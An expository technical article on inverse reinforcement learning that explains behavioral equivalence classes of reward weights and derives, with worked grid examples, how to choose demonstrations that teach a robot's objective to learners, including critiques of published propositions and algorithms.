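# Behavioral equivalence classes of reward weights and teaching people a robot's objective by demonstration

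## What a robot's reward weights are, and why behavior does not fix them

A robot that chooses its own actions needs a measure of how good an outcome is. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with such agents, this measure is a reward function, which gives a number to every step the robot takes. Designers often write the function as a weighted sum of the features of the world that matter, and the number attached to each feature is its reward weight. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from behavior that an observer assumes is optimal, or nearly so. The behavior does not determine a single set of weights, because a whole region of weight vectors produces it. Researchers call that region the behavioral equivalence class (BEC), and someone who wants to teach a robot's objective by demonstration has to choose examples that narrow it.

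Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an example small enough to work through by hand, in which a delivery robot carries a package across a grid to a destination. Its reward has three features: moving out of a patch of mud, recharging the battery, and taking an action of any kind. Their weights are in the ratio −3 to 3.5 to −1, so the penalty for mud equals the penalty for three actions, and the reward for a recharge offsets three and a half. Lee and colleagues assume that an observer knows the map, the possible moves and the features, but not the three weights. How much can the observer learn about the weights by watching the robot?

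### The robot's decision problem

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S (where the robot is and whether it has the package), a set of actions A, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution S₀ over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. On the delivery grid, each action in a given state has only one possible result.

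A policy, written π, assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action in that state. The optimal policy π* has the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and γ is the discount factor. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep γ below 1 so that the total over an endless future stays finite. Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, also allows γ = 1, which leaves later rewards undiscounted.

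The delivery task is a family of MDPs, which Lee calls a domain. The MDPs share their actions, discount and reward but differ in layout. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper by the same team, introduced the domain by adding mud to an older test problem, the Taxi domain. Lee generated 25,600 possible demonstrations by moving the robot, its cargo, the mud and the recharging station around the grid. Each demonstration is the trajectory that the optimal policy produces from some start. Lee sets out to teach the weights because they apply to every layout, whereas a policy for one layout is of little use on another.

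In symbols, the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in s′ is

R(s, a, s′) = w · φ(s, a, s′),

where φ lists the feature values and w lists the weights; w* stands for the robot's true vector. For the delivery robot each entry of φ is 0 or 1. Brown and Niekum point out that the linear form excludes very little in principle, since a feature can itself be any nonlinear function of the state. The restriction in practice is a different one. Lee designed the teaching methods for rewards that separate cleanly into features with a meaning of their own, and a person can hardly learn the weight of something that has no name.

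The linear form pays off when one adds up a whole course of behavior. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the weights outside the sum:

value of π = E[ Σ γ^t w · φₜ ] = w · E[ Σ γ^t φₜ ] = w · μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the feature counts, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature along the route (Abbeel and Ng call them "feature expectations"). A route's value depends only on these totals and the weights w, so two routes with equal feature counts have equal value under every possible w. Watching the robot choose between them would therefore reveal nothing about its weights.

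Suppose the straight route to the destination takes four actions and crosses one patch of mud, which the robot leaves on its third action. With γ = 1, the route's feature counts are (1, 0, 4) for mud patches, recharges and actions, and its value is (−3 × 1) + (3.5 × 0) + (−1 × 4) = −7. A detour around the mud takes six actions, so its counts are (0, 0, 6) and its value is −6. The robot therefore takes the detour. With a discount of γ = 0.9, the mud on the third action counts 0.81 and the four actions count 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439, so the straight route is worth about −5.87. The detour is worth about −4.69, so it is still the better choice.

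### Many weights, one route

An observer sees only the robot walking around the mud, not this arithmetic. Other weight vectors give the following values for the same two routes with γ = 1.

| Weights (mud, recharge, action) | Straight route | Detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 3.5, −1), the true ratio | −7 | −6 | detour |
| (−6, 7, −2) | −14 | −12 | detour |
| (−10, 3.5, −1) | −14 | −6 | detour |
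| (−3, −20, −1) | −7 | −6 | detour |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | either |
| (−1, 3.5, −1) | −5 | −6 | straight |

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every route's value by that number and leaves the order of the routes unchanged. Behavior can therefore reveal the ratios between weights but not their absolute size. With the all-zero vector, every route ties, so every policy is optimal, including the one observed. A robot that treats mud as three times worse than the real one does takes the same detour. Because this map has no recharging station, a robot with a penalty for recharging behaves the same as one with a reward for it. The detour rules out only the vector in the last row, whose mud penalty is too small to justify two extra actions.

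A problem is ill-posed when the data do not determine a unique solution, and IRL has been considered ill-posed from early on. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they worked out the set of rewards behind a given policy. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh observe that an agent whose reward is zero everywhere may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a real goal. An algorithm that always recognizes the zero reward must therefore get some agents with real goals wrong.

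In general, the ambiguity remains even when the policy is known completely, though more varied data can reduce it. On the delivery grid, for example, a map with a recharging station would let the recharge weight affect behavior. In a numerical example in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gave the learning procedure the full optimal policy and transition probabilities, with a discount of 0.95. The procedure found the wrong reward, although that reward's optimal policy was close to the true one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a result for agents that randomize, taking better actions more often instead of always taking the best. For any values one assigns to the states (zero at the final step), exactly one reward function makes the observed policy optimal with those values, so there are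 as many candidate rewards as ways to assign the values.

One source of this freedom is that the best route doesn't change if we assign every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. The additions cancel in pairs along a route, since the robot gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state and, one discounted step later, loses the same amount on leaving it. Over an endless route with γ below 1, only −Φ(start) remains. That amount is the same for every route from the same start, so the ranking of those routes stays the same. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), which credits the result to Ng and colleagues in 1999, concludes that any optimal policy is optimal under infinitely many reward functions. Few such changes are possible for the delivery robot, because its altered reward would still have to be a weighted sum of mud, recharging and actions. Choosing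 a few named features in advance thus removes a good deal of ambiguity, but it assumes that the list is right.

### Fixing the length of the vector

A simple fix for both scaling and the all-zero vector is to require the weight vector to have length 1. For the delivery robot, the length of (−3, 3.5, −1) is √(9 + 12.25 + 1), or about 4.72, and dividing by it gives (−0.64, 0.74, −0.21). With three weights, the vectors of length 1 form the surface of a sphere. The doubled vector (−6, 7, −2) scales to the same point on it as the original, and the all-zero vector is excluded because its length is 0. The point directly opposite w* reverses the robot's preferences, so that it seeks out mud, avoids the charger and prefers long routes.

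Lee and colleagues use the sphere to represent what a viewer might believe. A viewer who knows nothing is equally likely to have any point in mind. For their experiment, they started from the half of the sphere where actions lower the reward, because they assumed people expect a robot to be efficient. Each demonstration then rules out the part of the surface on one side of a plane through the center.

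The choice of length measure is a convention. Lee's thesis uses Euclidean length, while the 2021 paper used the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Abbeel and Ng also use that sum in their theory, but they keep it at or below 1 to bound the rewards. Fixing the sum at 1 turns the sphere into an octahedron with the same directions on it, so behavior stays the same. The area of a given region does change, which affects any measure of information that relies on area.

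Normalization does not remove the remaining ambiguity. The vector (−10, 3.5, −1) normalizes to (−0.94, 0.33, −0.09), which differs from w* but still sends the robot around the mud. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward as only "partially identifiable" from a policy. They add that the learner also needs a correct model of how behavior follows from reward, and nobody has one for human behavior. This second problem largely disappears on the demonstrator's side when the demonstrator is a robot that plans optimally. It returns when the viewer is a person, because the robot must then guess how people draw conclusions from what they see.

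### Choosing what to show

An observer who doesn't choose the demonstrations may wait a long time for an informative one, but a teacher who knows the robot's reward weights can select informative demonstrations. Machine teaching studies how to make that selection. It reverses the usual machine learning task, because the teacher starts with what the learner should learn and looks for data that will teach it.

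Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, show the gain with a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 from examples labeled as above or below it. To get within 0.001, a learner that receives random examples needs on the order of 1,000. One that chooses its own questions can halve the interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two, one just below it and one just above. Their general problem has a teacher, a learner, a cost for the teaching set D and a permitted error ε:

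minimize TeachingCost(D), subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ is what the learner concludes from D.

The teacher has to know how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line through the origin. A learner that fits by ordinary least squares needs only one example on the line. A learner that also shrinks its estimates toward zero will fit too flat a line to the same example, so the teacher must place the point off the line to compensate.

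For IRL the obvious target would be w* itself, and ill-posedness rules it out. Brown and Niekum therefore aim at behavior. They define the policy loss, or regret, of a learner's estimate ŵ as

Loss(w*, ŵ) = w* · (μ(π*) − μ(π̂)),

where π̂ is the policy that is optimal under ŵ. Both policies are scored by the teacher's weights. A learner who believes (−10, 3.5, −1) loses nothing on the map with the two-action detour. On a map where the way around takes four extra actions, that learner would still go around and lose 1, because the true weights make the mud cheaper. The teaching problem is then to find the fewest demonstrations (or the fewest individual steps) that bring the loss down to ε, with ε = 0 for exact teaching. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* puts it as the least effort that leaves the learner with the same optimal policy as the target reward. Lee and colleagues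 turn the problem around for human viewers: they fix the number of demonstrations and ask which ones bring the viewer's idea of the policy closest to the real one.

Researchers use this mathematics in two ways. In the first, a person teaches a robot. Abbeel and Ng observe that they can drive competently but could not write down the weights for driving well, whereas showing someone how to drive is easy. Brown and Niekum hope that studying optimal demonstrations will help people give better ones, and they use the size of the smallest teaching set as a lower bound on the number of questions a robot must ask when it chooses its own questions. In the second, a robot teaches a person, such as an engineer who has to certify the delivery robot. Lee and colleagues doubt that people can easily work out a robot's route from its weights, especially when the features are many or hard to define. The teacher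 knows more about the learner in the first use, because a programmer can read a robot's learning rule but can only hypothesize about how the engineer learns.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such teaching works. Proofs and derivations establish which weights are consistent with a given behavior, provided that the reward is linear and the demonstrator optimal. Simulations use an algorithm as the learner and measure how many demonstrations it needs and how much reward it loses through errors, but a person may learn quite differently. Experiments with people test human learning directly, usually by asking participants to predict the robot's route on unfamiliar maps. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) report that such answers had 43% less regret than under a baseline when the teaching adapted to each learner's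 test results. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) adopts an earlier version of the team's cycle of demonstrations, tests and feedback. A correct prediction does not show whether the viewer inferred the weights or copied a pattern, and finding out requires studies of how people reason about another agent's goals.

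## Derivation of the weights that make a policy or a demonstration optimal

The delivery robot's detour ruled out mud penalties too small to justify two extra actions. Applying the same reasoning to every choice a robot makes gives the full set of weight vectors that explain its behavior. This reasoning assumes that the robot never takes an action when a better one is available.

### From one choice to one inequality

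Suppose the robot is in state s, takes action a and then follows its policy π. Write μ(s, a) for the feature counts it can expect from that point on:

μ(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^t φₜ | first state s, first action a, π thereafter ].

The value of this course of behavior is w · μ(s, a), which reinforcement learning calls the Q-value of the action. Another action b, also followed by π, has the value w · μ(s, b). If a is the best choice, it must be at least as good as b, so

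w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

An observer who knows the map and the policy can compute both feature counts, so only w is unknown. The inequality holds for every weight vector that makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with the difference between the counts. These vectors form a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. The same subtraction works for whole routes. In the delivery example with γ = 1, the detour's counts minus the straight route's are (0, 0, 6) − (1, 0, 4) = (−1, 0, 2). The mud weight can therefore be at most twice the action weight. Both weights are negative, so the penalty for a patch of mud is at least as large as the penalty for two actions. The middle entry is zero, so the detour gives no information about the recharging weight.

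A policy makes such a choice in every state, so its BEC is the set of weights that satisfy the inequality for every state s, every optimal action a in that state and every alternative b. The BEC of a demonstration uses only the inequalities for the states and actions along the demonstrated route. These are a subset of the policy's inequalities, so the demonstration's BEC always contains the policy's BEC.

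The weights that satisfy these inequalities form a convex cone. The cone contains every positive multiple of its members, since scaling the weights by a positive number leaves behavior unchanged. If w and v both satisfy the inequalities, so does w + v, because the sum of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. The average of any two weight vectors in the cone is therefore also in the cone, which has no holes or separate pieces.

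Brown and Niekum credit the result to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The original version, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces, uses matrices and lets every state have its own reward. Number the actions so that the policy always picks a₁. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, with one row per state, and let R be the column of state rewards. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

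(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ⪰ 0,

where I is the identity matrix and ⪰ means that every entry is at least zero. The lecture proof by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begins with the Q-values. The robot receives the reward of its present state whichever action it takes, so that term cancels and only the expected value of the next state matters. If V is the column of state values, the condition becomes P_a₁V ⪰ P_aV. The values themselves satisfy V = R + γP_a₁V, hence V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, and substituting this gives the formula. For a reward built from features, Brown and Niekum replace R with Φw, where each row of Φ lists the features of one state.

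Both versions cover only one-action deviations, in which the robot takes one different action and then returns to its policy. But the inequalities also rule out a better plan that departs from the policy many times. Suppose they all hold, and take a plan that departs n times before returning to π for good. At its last departure, the plan takes some action b and then follows π. By the inequality for that state, replacing b with the policy's own action does not lower the plan's value. Repeating this step removes every departure, so the original plan was no better than π. The same holds for a plan that never returns to π, because whatever happens after step n contributes at most an amount proportional to γ^n, which shrinks to zero when γ is below 1. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, covers the general case with chance outcomes. The argument requires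 an inequality for every state in which a plan might depart.

### The six-cell grid

Brown and Niekum illustrate the derivation with a grid of two rows and three columns. The episode ends in the top left cell. The top middle cell is grey and the other five, including the end cell, are white. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move off the grid leaves it where it is. It receives w₀ for each step in a white cell and w₁ for each step in the grey one, and the discount factor is 0.9. It receives the end cell's reward once, on arrival.

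The policy to explain avoids the grey cell. From the top right, the robot goes down, along the bottom row and up to the end. Adding up the discounted steps gives the feature counts for each starting cell.

| Start | Moves under the policy | White count | Grey count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | down, left, left, up | 4.0951 | 0 |
| Bottom right | left, left, up | 3.439 | 0 |
| Bottom middle | left, up | 2.71 | 0 |
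| Bottom left | up | 1.9 | 0 |
| Grey cell | left | 0.9 | 1 |

The critical decision comes in the top right cell. If the robot goes left instead of down, it passes through the grey cell and reaches the end two steps later, with counts of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 for white and 0.9 for grey. The longer way must be at least as good:

w₀ + 0.9w₀ + 0.81w₀ + 0.729w₀ + 0.6561w₀ ≥ w₀ + 0.9w₁ + 0.81w₀.

Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides and dividing by 0.9 gives (1 + 0.81 + 0.729)w₀ ≥ w₁, or 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁.

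The other condition comes from the robot's move in the bottom left cell. It goes straight up to the end, though it could first push against the wall and spend another step on white, which would raise its white count from 1.9 to 2.71. Going straight up is therefore optimal only if 1.9w₀ ≥ 2.71w₀, which requires w₀ ≤ 0. If w₀ were positive, the robot would delay reaching the end for as long as possible.

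The five cells in which the robot acts offer three alternatives each, so there are fifteen inequalities in all. Twelve of them reduce to w₀ ≤ 0. The choice in the top right cell gives 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. In the bottom middle cell, the robot moves left when it could go up into the grey, which gives w₀ ≥ w₁. In the grey cell it leaves at once when it could push against the wall, which gives 0.1w₀ ≥ w₁. Brown and Niekum find that two conditions are enough to define the policy's BEC:

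w₀ ≤ 0 and 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁.

The reward for a white cell must therefore be zero or negative, and the penalty for the grey cell must be at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. The region sets no upper limit on the grey penalty, so a robot with a grey penalty 300 times the white penalty behaves exactly like one with a grey penalty three times the white penalty.

A demonstration that starts in the top right cell includes the critical decision, so its BEC equals that of the whole policy. One that starts in the bottom right cell never reaches that decision and shows only that the robot prefers to reach the end through the bottom left cell rather than the grey one. Its BEC is therefore the larger region w₀ ≤ 0 and w₀ ≥ w₁. Brown and Niekum give this as their example of a less informative demonstration and point out that it leaves open the possibility that white and grey have the same weight.

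The next table shows whether each of eight weight vectors lies in each of the two regions. "Around" and "through" are the values of the two routes from the top right cell.

| Weights (white, grey) | Around | Through | Best from the top right | In the policy's BEC? | In the bottom-right demonstration's BEC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −4) | −4.10 | −5.41 | around | yes | yes |
| (−1, −3) | −4.10 | −4.51 | around | yes | yes |
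| (−1, −2.539) | −4.10 | −4.10 | tie | yes, on the boundary | yes |
| (−1, −2) | −4.10 | −3.61 | through | no | yes |
| (−1, −1) | −4.10 | −2.71 | through | no | yes, on the boundary |
| (−1, −0.5) | −4.10 | −2.26 | through | no | no |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −0.90 | around, or staying on white forever | yes, on the boundary | yes, on the boundary |
| (1, −4) | 4.10 | −1.79 | staying on white forever, worth 10 | no | no |

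The vectors (−1, −2) and (−1, −1) account for the difference between the two demonstrations. A learner who has seen only the bottom row may believe either vector, and would then send a robot starting at the top right through the grey cell.

### Removing redundant inequalities

Two of the four distinct inequalities on the grid are redundant. If w₀ ≤ 0 and 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁, then w₀ ≥ w₁, because multiplying a negative number by 2.539 lowers it. The condition 0.1w₀ ≥ w₁ follows in the same way. A map with hundreds of states produces too many inequalities to compare by eye, so Brown and Niekum use linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear conditions.

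The test takes one inequality at a time. To check whether d · w ≥ 0 is redundant, remove it and find the lowest value that d · w can take under the inequalities that remain. If that value is still at least zero, the others already enforce the condition and it can go. If the value falls below zero, the constraint is binding. (A cone extends without limit, so in practice the program also needs bounds on the weights, such as −1 to 1.)

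The constraint w₀ ≥ w₁ is redundant because the minimum of w₀ − w₁ under the other three inequalities is not below 0. The constraint 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ is necessary. Without it, the vector (−1, −1) satisfies all the remaining conditions but gives 2.539w₀ − w₁ = −1.539. Removing this constraint would therefore allow weights that send the robot through the grey cell.

Brown and Niekum first scale every inequality to the same length, then drop duplicates and trivial inequalities in which d is zero. They go through the remaining list once, deleting each redundant constraint as soon as they find it. If two copies of a constraint remain, each makes the other redundant, so marking both before deleting either would lose the constraint. A teacher has to convey the binding constraints that are left, and SCOT, the algorithm Brown and Niekum built on this list, selects demonstrations by which of those constraints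 they cover.

### Measuring the remaining uncertainty

A list of constraints doesn't show how large a set of weights satisfies them. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats a larger BEC as greater potential uncertainty about w*, so it needs a way to measure the BEC's size. The BEC is a cone with infinite volume, so any such measure has to bound it.

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, by Cakmak and Lopes, introduced a method for choosing the most informative demonstrations of a sequential task. As Brown and Niekum describe it, the method draws random points from a box in which every weight runs from −1 to 1 and calculates the share that falls inside the cone. On the six-cell grid, the exact share is 12.5% for the bottom-right demonstration and 4.9% for the top-right demonstration.

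Lee and colleagues measure the area that remains on the sphere of unit-length weights. With two weights the sphere is a circle, and the bottom-right demonstration leaves a 45-degree arc, again 12.5%. The top-right demonstration leaves 21.5 degrees, or 6.0%. The box gives a smaller share because it holds more points toward its corners than in other directions. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure volume inside a ball of radius 1, which gives the same share as the sphere's surface. For the delivery robot, Lee and colleagues derive from the detour that actions lower the reward and that mud lowers it at least as much as two actions do. These two constraints leave the part of the sphere between two planes that meet at about 26.6 degrees, or 7.4% of the surface.

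The volume of the remaining set of weights is a poor guide to when teaching should stop. Cakmak and Lopes stop once the estimated volume falls below a threshold, but Brown and Niekum object that the right threshold differs from one task to the next. In the grid, a threshold of 3% cannot be reached, because even the complete policy leaves 4.9% of the box, while a threshold of 15% would accept the bottom-right demonstration even though it permits (−1, −2). Computing the volume exactly also takes a lot of computation, and simple random sampling is known to fail when there are many features.

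A subtler problem arises when two actions are equally good in some state and the robot demonstrates both. The learner obtains d · w ≥ 0 and −d · w ≥ 0, so d · w = 0. The region collapses onto a flat surface and its volume is zero, even though the learner may still be uncertain about most of the weights. Suppose the delivery robot's mud penalty were worth exactly two actions, and it sometimes took the detour and sometimes the straight route. A viewer who saw both routes would know the exact ratio of the mud weight to the action weight. The area left on the sphere would be zero, but the viewer would not know whether the robot's objective rewards or penalizes recharging.

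A demonstration can never shrink the region below the policy's own BEC, but other kinds of feedback can. Larian and colleagues compare several and find that unlimited comparisons between pairs of routes constrain the weights most. These pairs can include routes the robot would never take. Suppose the true weights on the six-cell grid are (−1, −4). The robot would rather push against the wall twice and then go around than go through the grey cell (−5.22 against −5.41), so the penalty for grey must be at least 3.79 times the penalty for white. With three pushes, it prefers the grey cell (−5.70 against −5.41), so the ratio can be at most 4.32. Demonstrations on this map give no upper limit for the ratio.

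### Ties on the boundary

The inequalities require only that the robot's action be at least as good as any other, so the BEC includes its boundary, where some other action is exactly as good. According to Brown and Niekum's Proposition 1, a learner with any weight vector in the BEC of the optimal policy has no policy loss, provided that the vector doesn't assign the same reward to every state. This seems too strong as worded. The counterexample here is a deduction from their definitions, not one of their results.

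Let the true weights be (−1, −4), and suppose the learner settles on (−1, −2.539). The learner's vector satisfies both constraints and gives white and grey cells different rewards, so the proposition applies. But under the learner's weights the two routes from the top right cell are equally good, and the definition of the BEC allows the learner to choose the one through the grey cell. Under the true weights that route is worth −5.41 and the way around is worth −4.10, a loss of 1.31. Brown and Niekum assume elsewhere that an optimal policy that randomizes gives equal probability to all its best actions. Under that assumption, the expected loss from the top right cell is still about 0.66.

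The vector (0, −1) does worse. It gives white cells zero reward, so a learner who starts in the top right can push against the wall forever without penalty. Under the true weights, that learner's total reward is −10, which is 5.90 lower than the reward for going around.

Proposition 1 is said to follow directly from the definition of the BEC. The definition guarantees that the robot's policy is one of the best under the learner's weights. But the loss depends on the policy the learner adopts, which can differ from the robot's when several policies tie. The proposition holds if the learner always breaks ties as the robot does, or if the learner's weights lie strictly inside the region and the robot's best action is unique in every state.

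Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, a paper of which both Brown and Niekum are authors, address the difficulty directly. They want a short test, which they compare to a driver's test, of whether a robot's reward agrees with a person's. They use the name "consistent reward set" for the BEC and call membership in it a "necessary, but not sufficient" condition. Rewards on its boundary can make additional policies optimal, and some of those may be bad by the person's standards. Their replacement is the aligned reward set:

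ARS(R) = { R′ : every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R }.

Brown and colleagues test for membership by requiring the strict inequality w′ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0 for every state s, every action a that is optimal under R and every action b that is not. The feature counts μ are computed for a policy that is optimal under R. They prove that this test is sufficient by first using policy improvement to show that the inequalities make that policy optimal under w′ too. Its Q-values are then the optimal Q-values under w′, so each b is strictly worse than each a, and no policy that ever chooses b can be optimal under w′.

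On the six-cell grid, with true weights (−1, −4), the test becomes w₀ < 0 and 2.539w₀ > w₁. The vector (−1, −3) passes, since −2.539 is greater than −3. The vectors (−1, −2.539) and (0, −1) correctly fail, because each turns one of the strict inequalities into an equality.

The strict test can also fail a learner who behaves optimally when the true weights produce a tie. Suppose the true weights are (−1, −2.539), so that both routes from the top right are optimal, and the learner believes they are (−1, −4). The learner always goes around, which is one of the two best routes, so it loses no reward. But to pass the test, going through the grey cell must be worth more under the learner's weights than pushing against the wall once and then going around. The first is worth −5.41 and the second −4.69, so the learner fails. This too is a deduction from the definitions, and it agrees with Brown and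 colleagues, who present the inequalities only as a sufficient condition.

A learner that picks weights at random from the region has zero probability of landing on the boundary, because the boundary has no volume. Ng and Russell's heuristics also tend to avoid the boundary, because they favor rewards that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by as large a margin as possible. A person is more likely to end up there. Someone who watches the delivery robot make a two-action detour may well conclude that mud is as bad as two steps, a round number that lies exactly on the boundary. If that person then predicted the detour correctly, a teacher could not tell whether the belief was sound or the guess was lucky. Brown and colleagues prove a related limit for robots. If a tester can only observe the actions of a policy whose workings are hidden, no finite number of observations can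 establish exact alignment.

### Deviations longer than one action

The argument from policy improvement requires an inequality for every state in which a plan might depart from the policy. A complete policy provides all of these inequalities, but a single demonstration provides only those for states along its route. The formula for the demonstration's BEC still assumes that the robot returns to its own policy after the first different action, so it can miss constraints on the weights that the demonstration implies.

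The six-cell grid provides an example, again worked out here from the definitions. Suppose the robot starts in the bottom left cell and moves up to the end. Its alternatives are to push against a wall or move right. Under the formula, after any of these actions the robot resumes its policy, which leads straight back to the end over white cells. The calculation therefore never includes the grey cell, and the only resulting constraint is w₀ ≤ 0.

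If the grey cell gave a positive reward, with weights (−1, 1), the robot would go right, then up into the grey cell, and push against the top wall forever. That is worth −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, while moving up to the end is worth −1.9. An observer who sees the robot head for the end can therefore rule these weights out, although the formula allows them. Adding the missing constraint, w₁ ≤ 0, reduces the remaining weights from half of the circle of possible weights to a quarter.

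The plan into the grey cell departs from the policy first in the bottom left, then in the bottom middle, and then at every step in the grey cell. Correcting these departures one at a time would require inequalities for the bottom middle and grey cells, but this demonstration visits neither. The whole policy provides inequalities for every state, so it avoids this problem. Larian and colleagues note that the region derived from optimal demonstrations equals the policy's BEC once the demonstrations visit every state.

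On a map like this one, where each action has a single possible result, the formula may keep too many weights, but it never discards any that it should keep. Every inequality in it compares the demonstrated route with a route the robot could have taken, so the demonstration implies each one. If actions have chance outcomes, the formula may also discard weights that it should keep. The counts μ(s, a) then include branches that the demonstration didn't follow, and the formula assumes the robot's policy in those branches too, even for weights that would make some other behavior better there.

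Lee and colleagues justify using only one-action deviations as efficient to compute because longer ones "often only yield redundant constraints." The constraints from longer deviations are always redundant for a complete policy, but for a single demonstration this depends on the route. On the six-cell grid, the one-action formula misses nothing when the demonstration starts in the bottom right, but it misses half of the answer when the demonstration starts in the bottom left. A teacher who ranks demonstrations by the area of possible weights they leave would therefore undervalue the one from the bottom left.

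We can fix this by comparing whole routes, as Lee and colleagues do when they model what a person expects the robot to do. They take a weight vector the person might believe, compute the best route under it from the same start, and subtract that route's feature counts from the demonstration's. In the bottom-left example, a person who believes (−1, 1) expects the robot to settle in the grey cell, with counts of 1.9 for white and 8.1 for grey. The demonstration's counts are 1.9 and 0, so the difference is (0, −8.1). This gives the constraint that the one-action formula missed, −8.1w₁ ≥ 0.

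## Derivation of the smallest set of demonstrations

One demonstration can convey several binding constraints at once, so a teacher may need far fewer demonstrations than constraints. Brown and Niekum state the task of finding the fewest as a machine teaching problem:

minimize |D|, subject to Loss(w*, ŵ) ≤ ε and ŵ = IRL(D).

Here ŵ is the weight vector the learner infers from the demonstrations D, and |D| is the number of either trajectories or single steps (a state and the action taken there).

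A direct search would run an IRL algorithm on every subset of the available demonstrations. A map with 25 possible starts and one route from each gives about 33.5 million subsets, so this search is impractical on all but the smallest maps.

### Replacing regret with the BEC

Brown and Niekum avoid the repeated IRL runs by changing the condition on the learner. If the demonstrations rule out every weight vector outside the policy's BEC, the learner must choose one inside it, and its regret is zero (apart from ties on the boundary). The teacher therefore needs a set of demonstrations D whose BEC equals the policy's. Demonstrations cannot identify w* itself, because they cannot distinguish between the weight vectors inside that region.

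Equality of the two regions is enough for any learner that picks weights consistent with the demonstrations it has seen, but a particular learner may need less. Suppose a learner on the six-cell grid starts out believing the weights are (−1, −10) and changes its belief only when a demonstration contradicts it. That learner already behaves optimally and needs no demonstrations. Equality is therefore the right target for a teacher who doesn't know which of the consistent weights the learner will choose. It also corresponds to ε = 0. A teacher who tolerates some regret might need fewer demonstrations, but the method below does not look for these smaller sets.

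### Shrinking the volume greedily

Cakmak and Lopes had addressed the problem in 2012 with an algorithm that Brown and Niekum call Uncertainty Volume Minimization (UVM). For each possible start, it adds the robot's optimal route to the demonstrations chosen so far and estimates how much of the box of weights would remain. It keeps the route that leaves the least, then repeats the comparison. UVM is greedy, meaning it takes the best next step each time and never revises earlier choices. If the policy randomizes, UVM chooses the start that leaves the least on average, samples several routes from there and keeps the most informative one.

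The algorithm chooses sensible starting points. One of Cakmak and Lopes's maps has two routes to the goal. When both kinds of terrain carry the same penalty, the algorithm starts the robot at the farthest point from which the two routes are equally long. When dark terrain carries a larger penalty, it starts the robot where the extra distance of one route roughly balances the extra penalty of the other. On a map with two equally valuable goals, a single demonstration is not enough, because a robot that walks to one goal might be avoiding the other.

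Cakmak and Lopes prove a bound for the algorithm, using a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. The theorem applies to quantities with diminishing returns, where adding an item to a large collection never helps more than adding it to a smaller part of that collection. Mathematicians call such quantities submodular. The volume that demonstrations remove is one of them, because a later demonstration can remove only what the earlier ones left. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the greedy set removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume that the best set of that size removes. (The printed version defines the quantity as minus the volume that remains. With that sign, the inequality would require the greedy set to leave less than the best possible set, so it has to refer to the volume removed.)

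The bound only weakly limits the remaining uncertainty. If the best set removes 95% of the box, the greedy set is guaranteed to remove only 60%, so it may leave 40% where the best set leaves 5%.

Brown and Niekum object to the volume threshold mainly because it does not limit regret. On the six-cell grid, the bottom-right demonstration leaves the same 12.5% of the box whether the robot's true weights are (−1, −4) or (−1, −40), so any volume threshold gives the same result in both cases. But if a learner concludes from the demonstration that the weights are (−1, −2), its regret from the top right is 1.31 under the first set of true weights and 33.71 under the second.

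With many features, random sampling can miss the remaining cone. Suppose a robot has 20 features and the demonstrations have revealed only the sign of each weight. The remaining cone fills 1/2²⁰ of the box, or about one millionth. A sample of 100,000 random points, the smallest that Brown and Niekum tried, would miss it about nine times in ten. The algorithm would then estimate the remaining uncertainty as zero, although the demonstrations had taught nothing about the ratios between the weights.

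Tied actions cause the same false report even when the volume is calculated exactly, and UVM favors routes that demonstrate them. Once a chosen route passes through a state with two equally good actions, the next best-scoring route is one that returns to that state and takes the other action, because it reduces the volume to zero. On one of Brown and Niekum's test grids, the algorithm stopped in this way without showing what to do from the upper right cell or giving the learner any evidence about the relative rewards of the red and grey cells.

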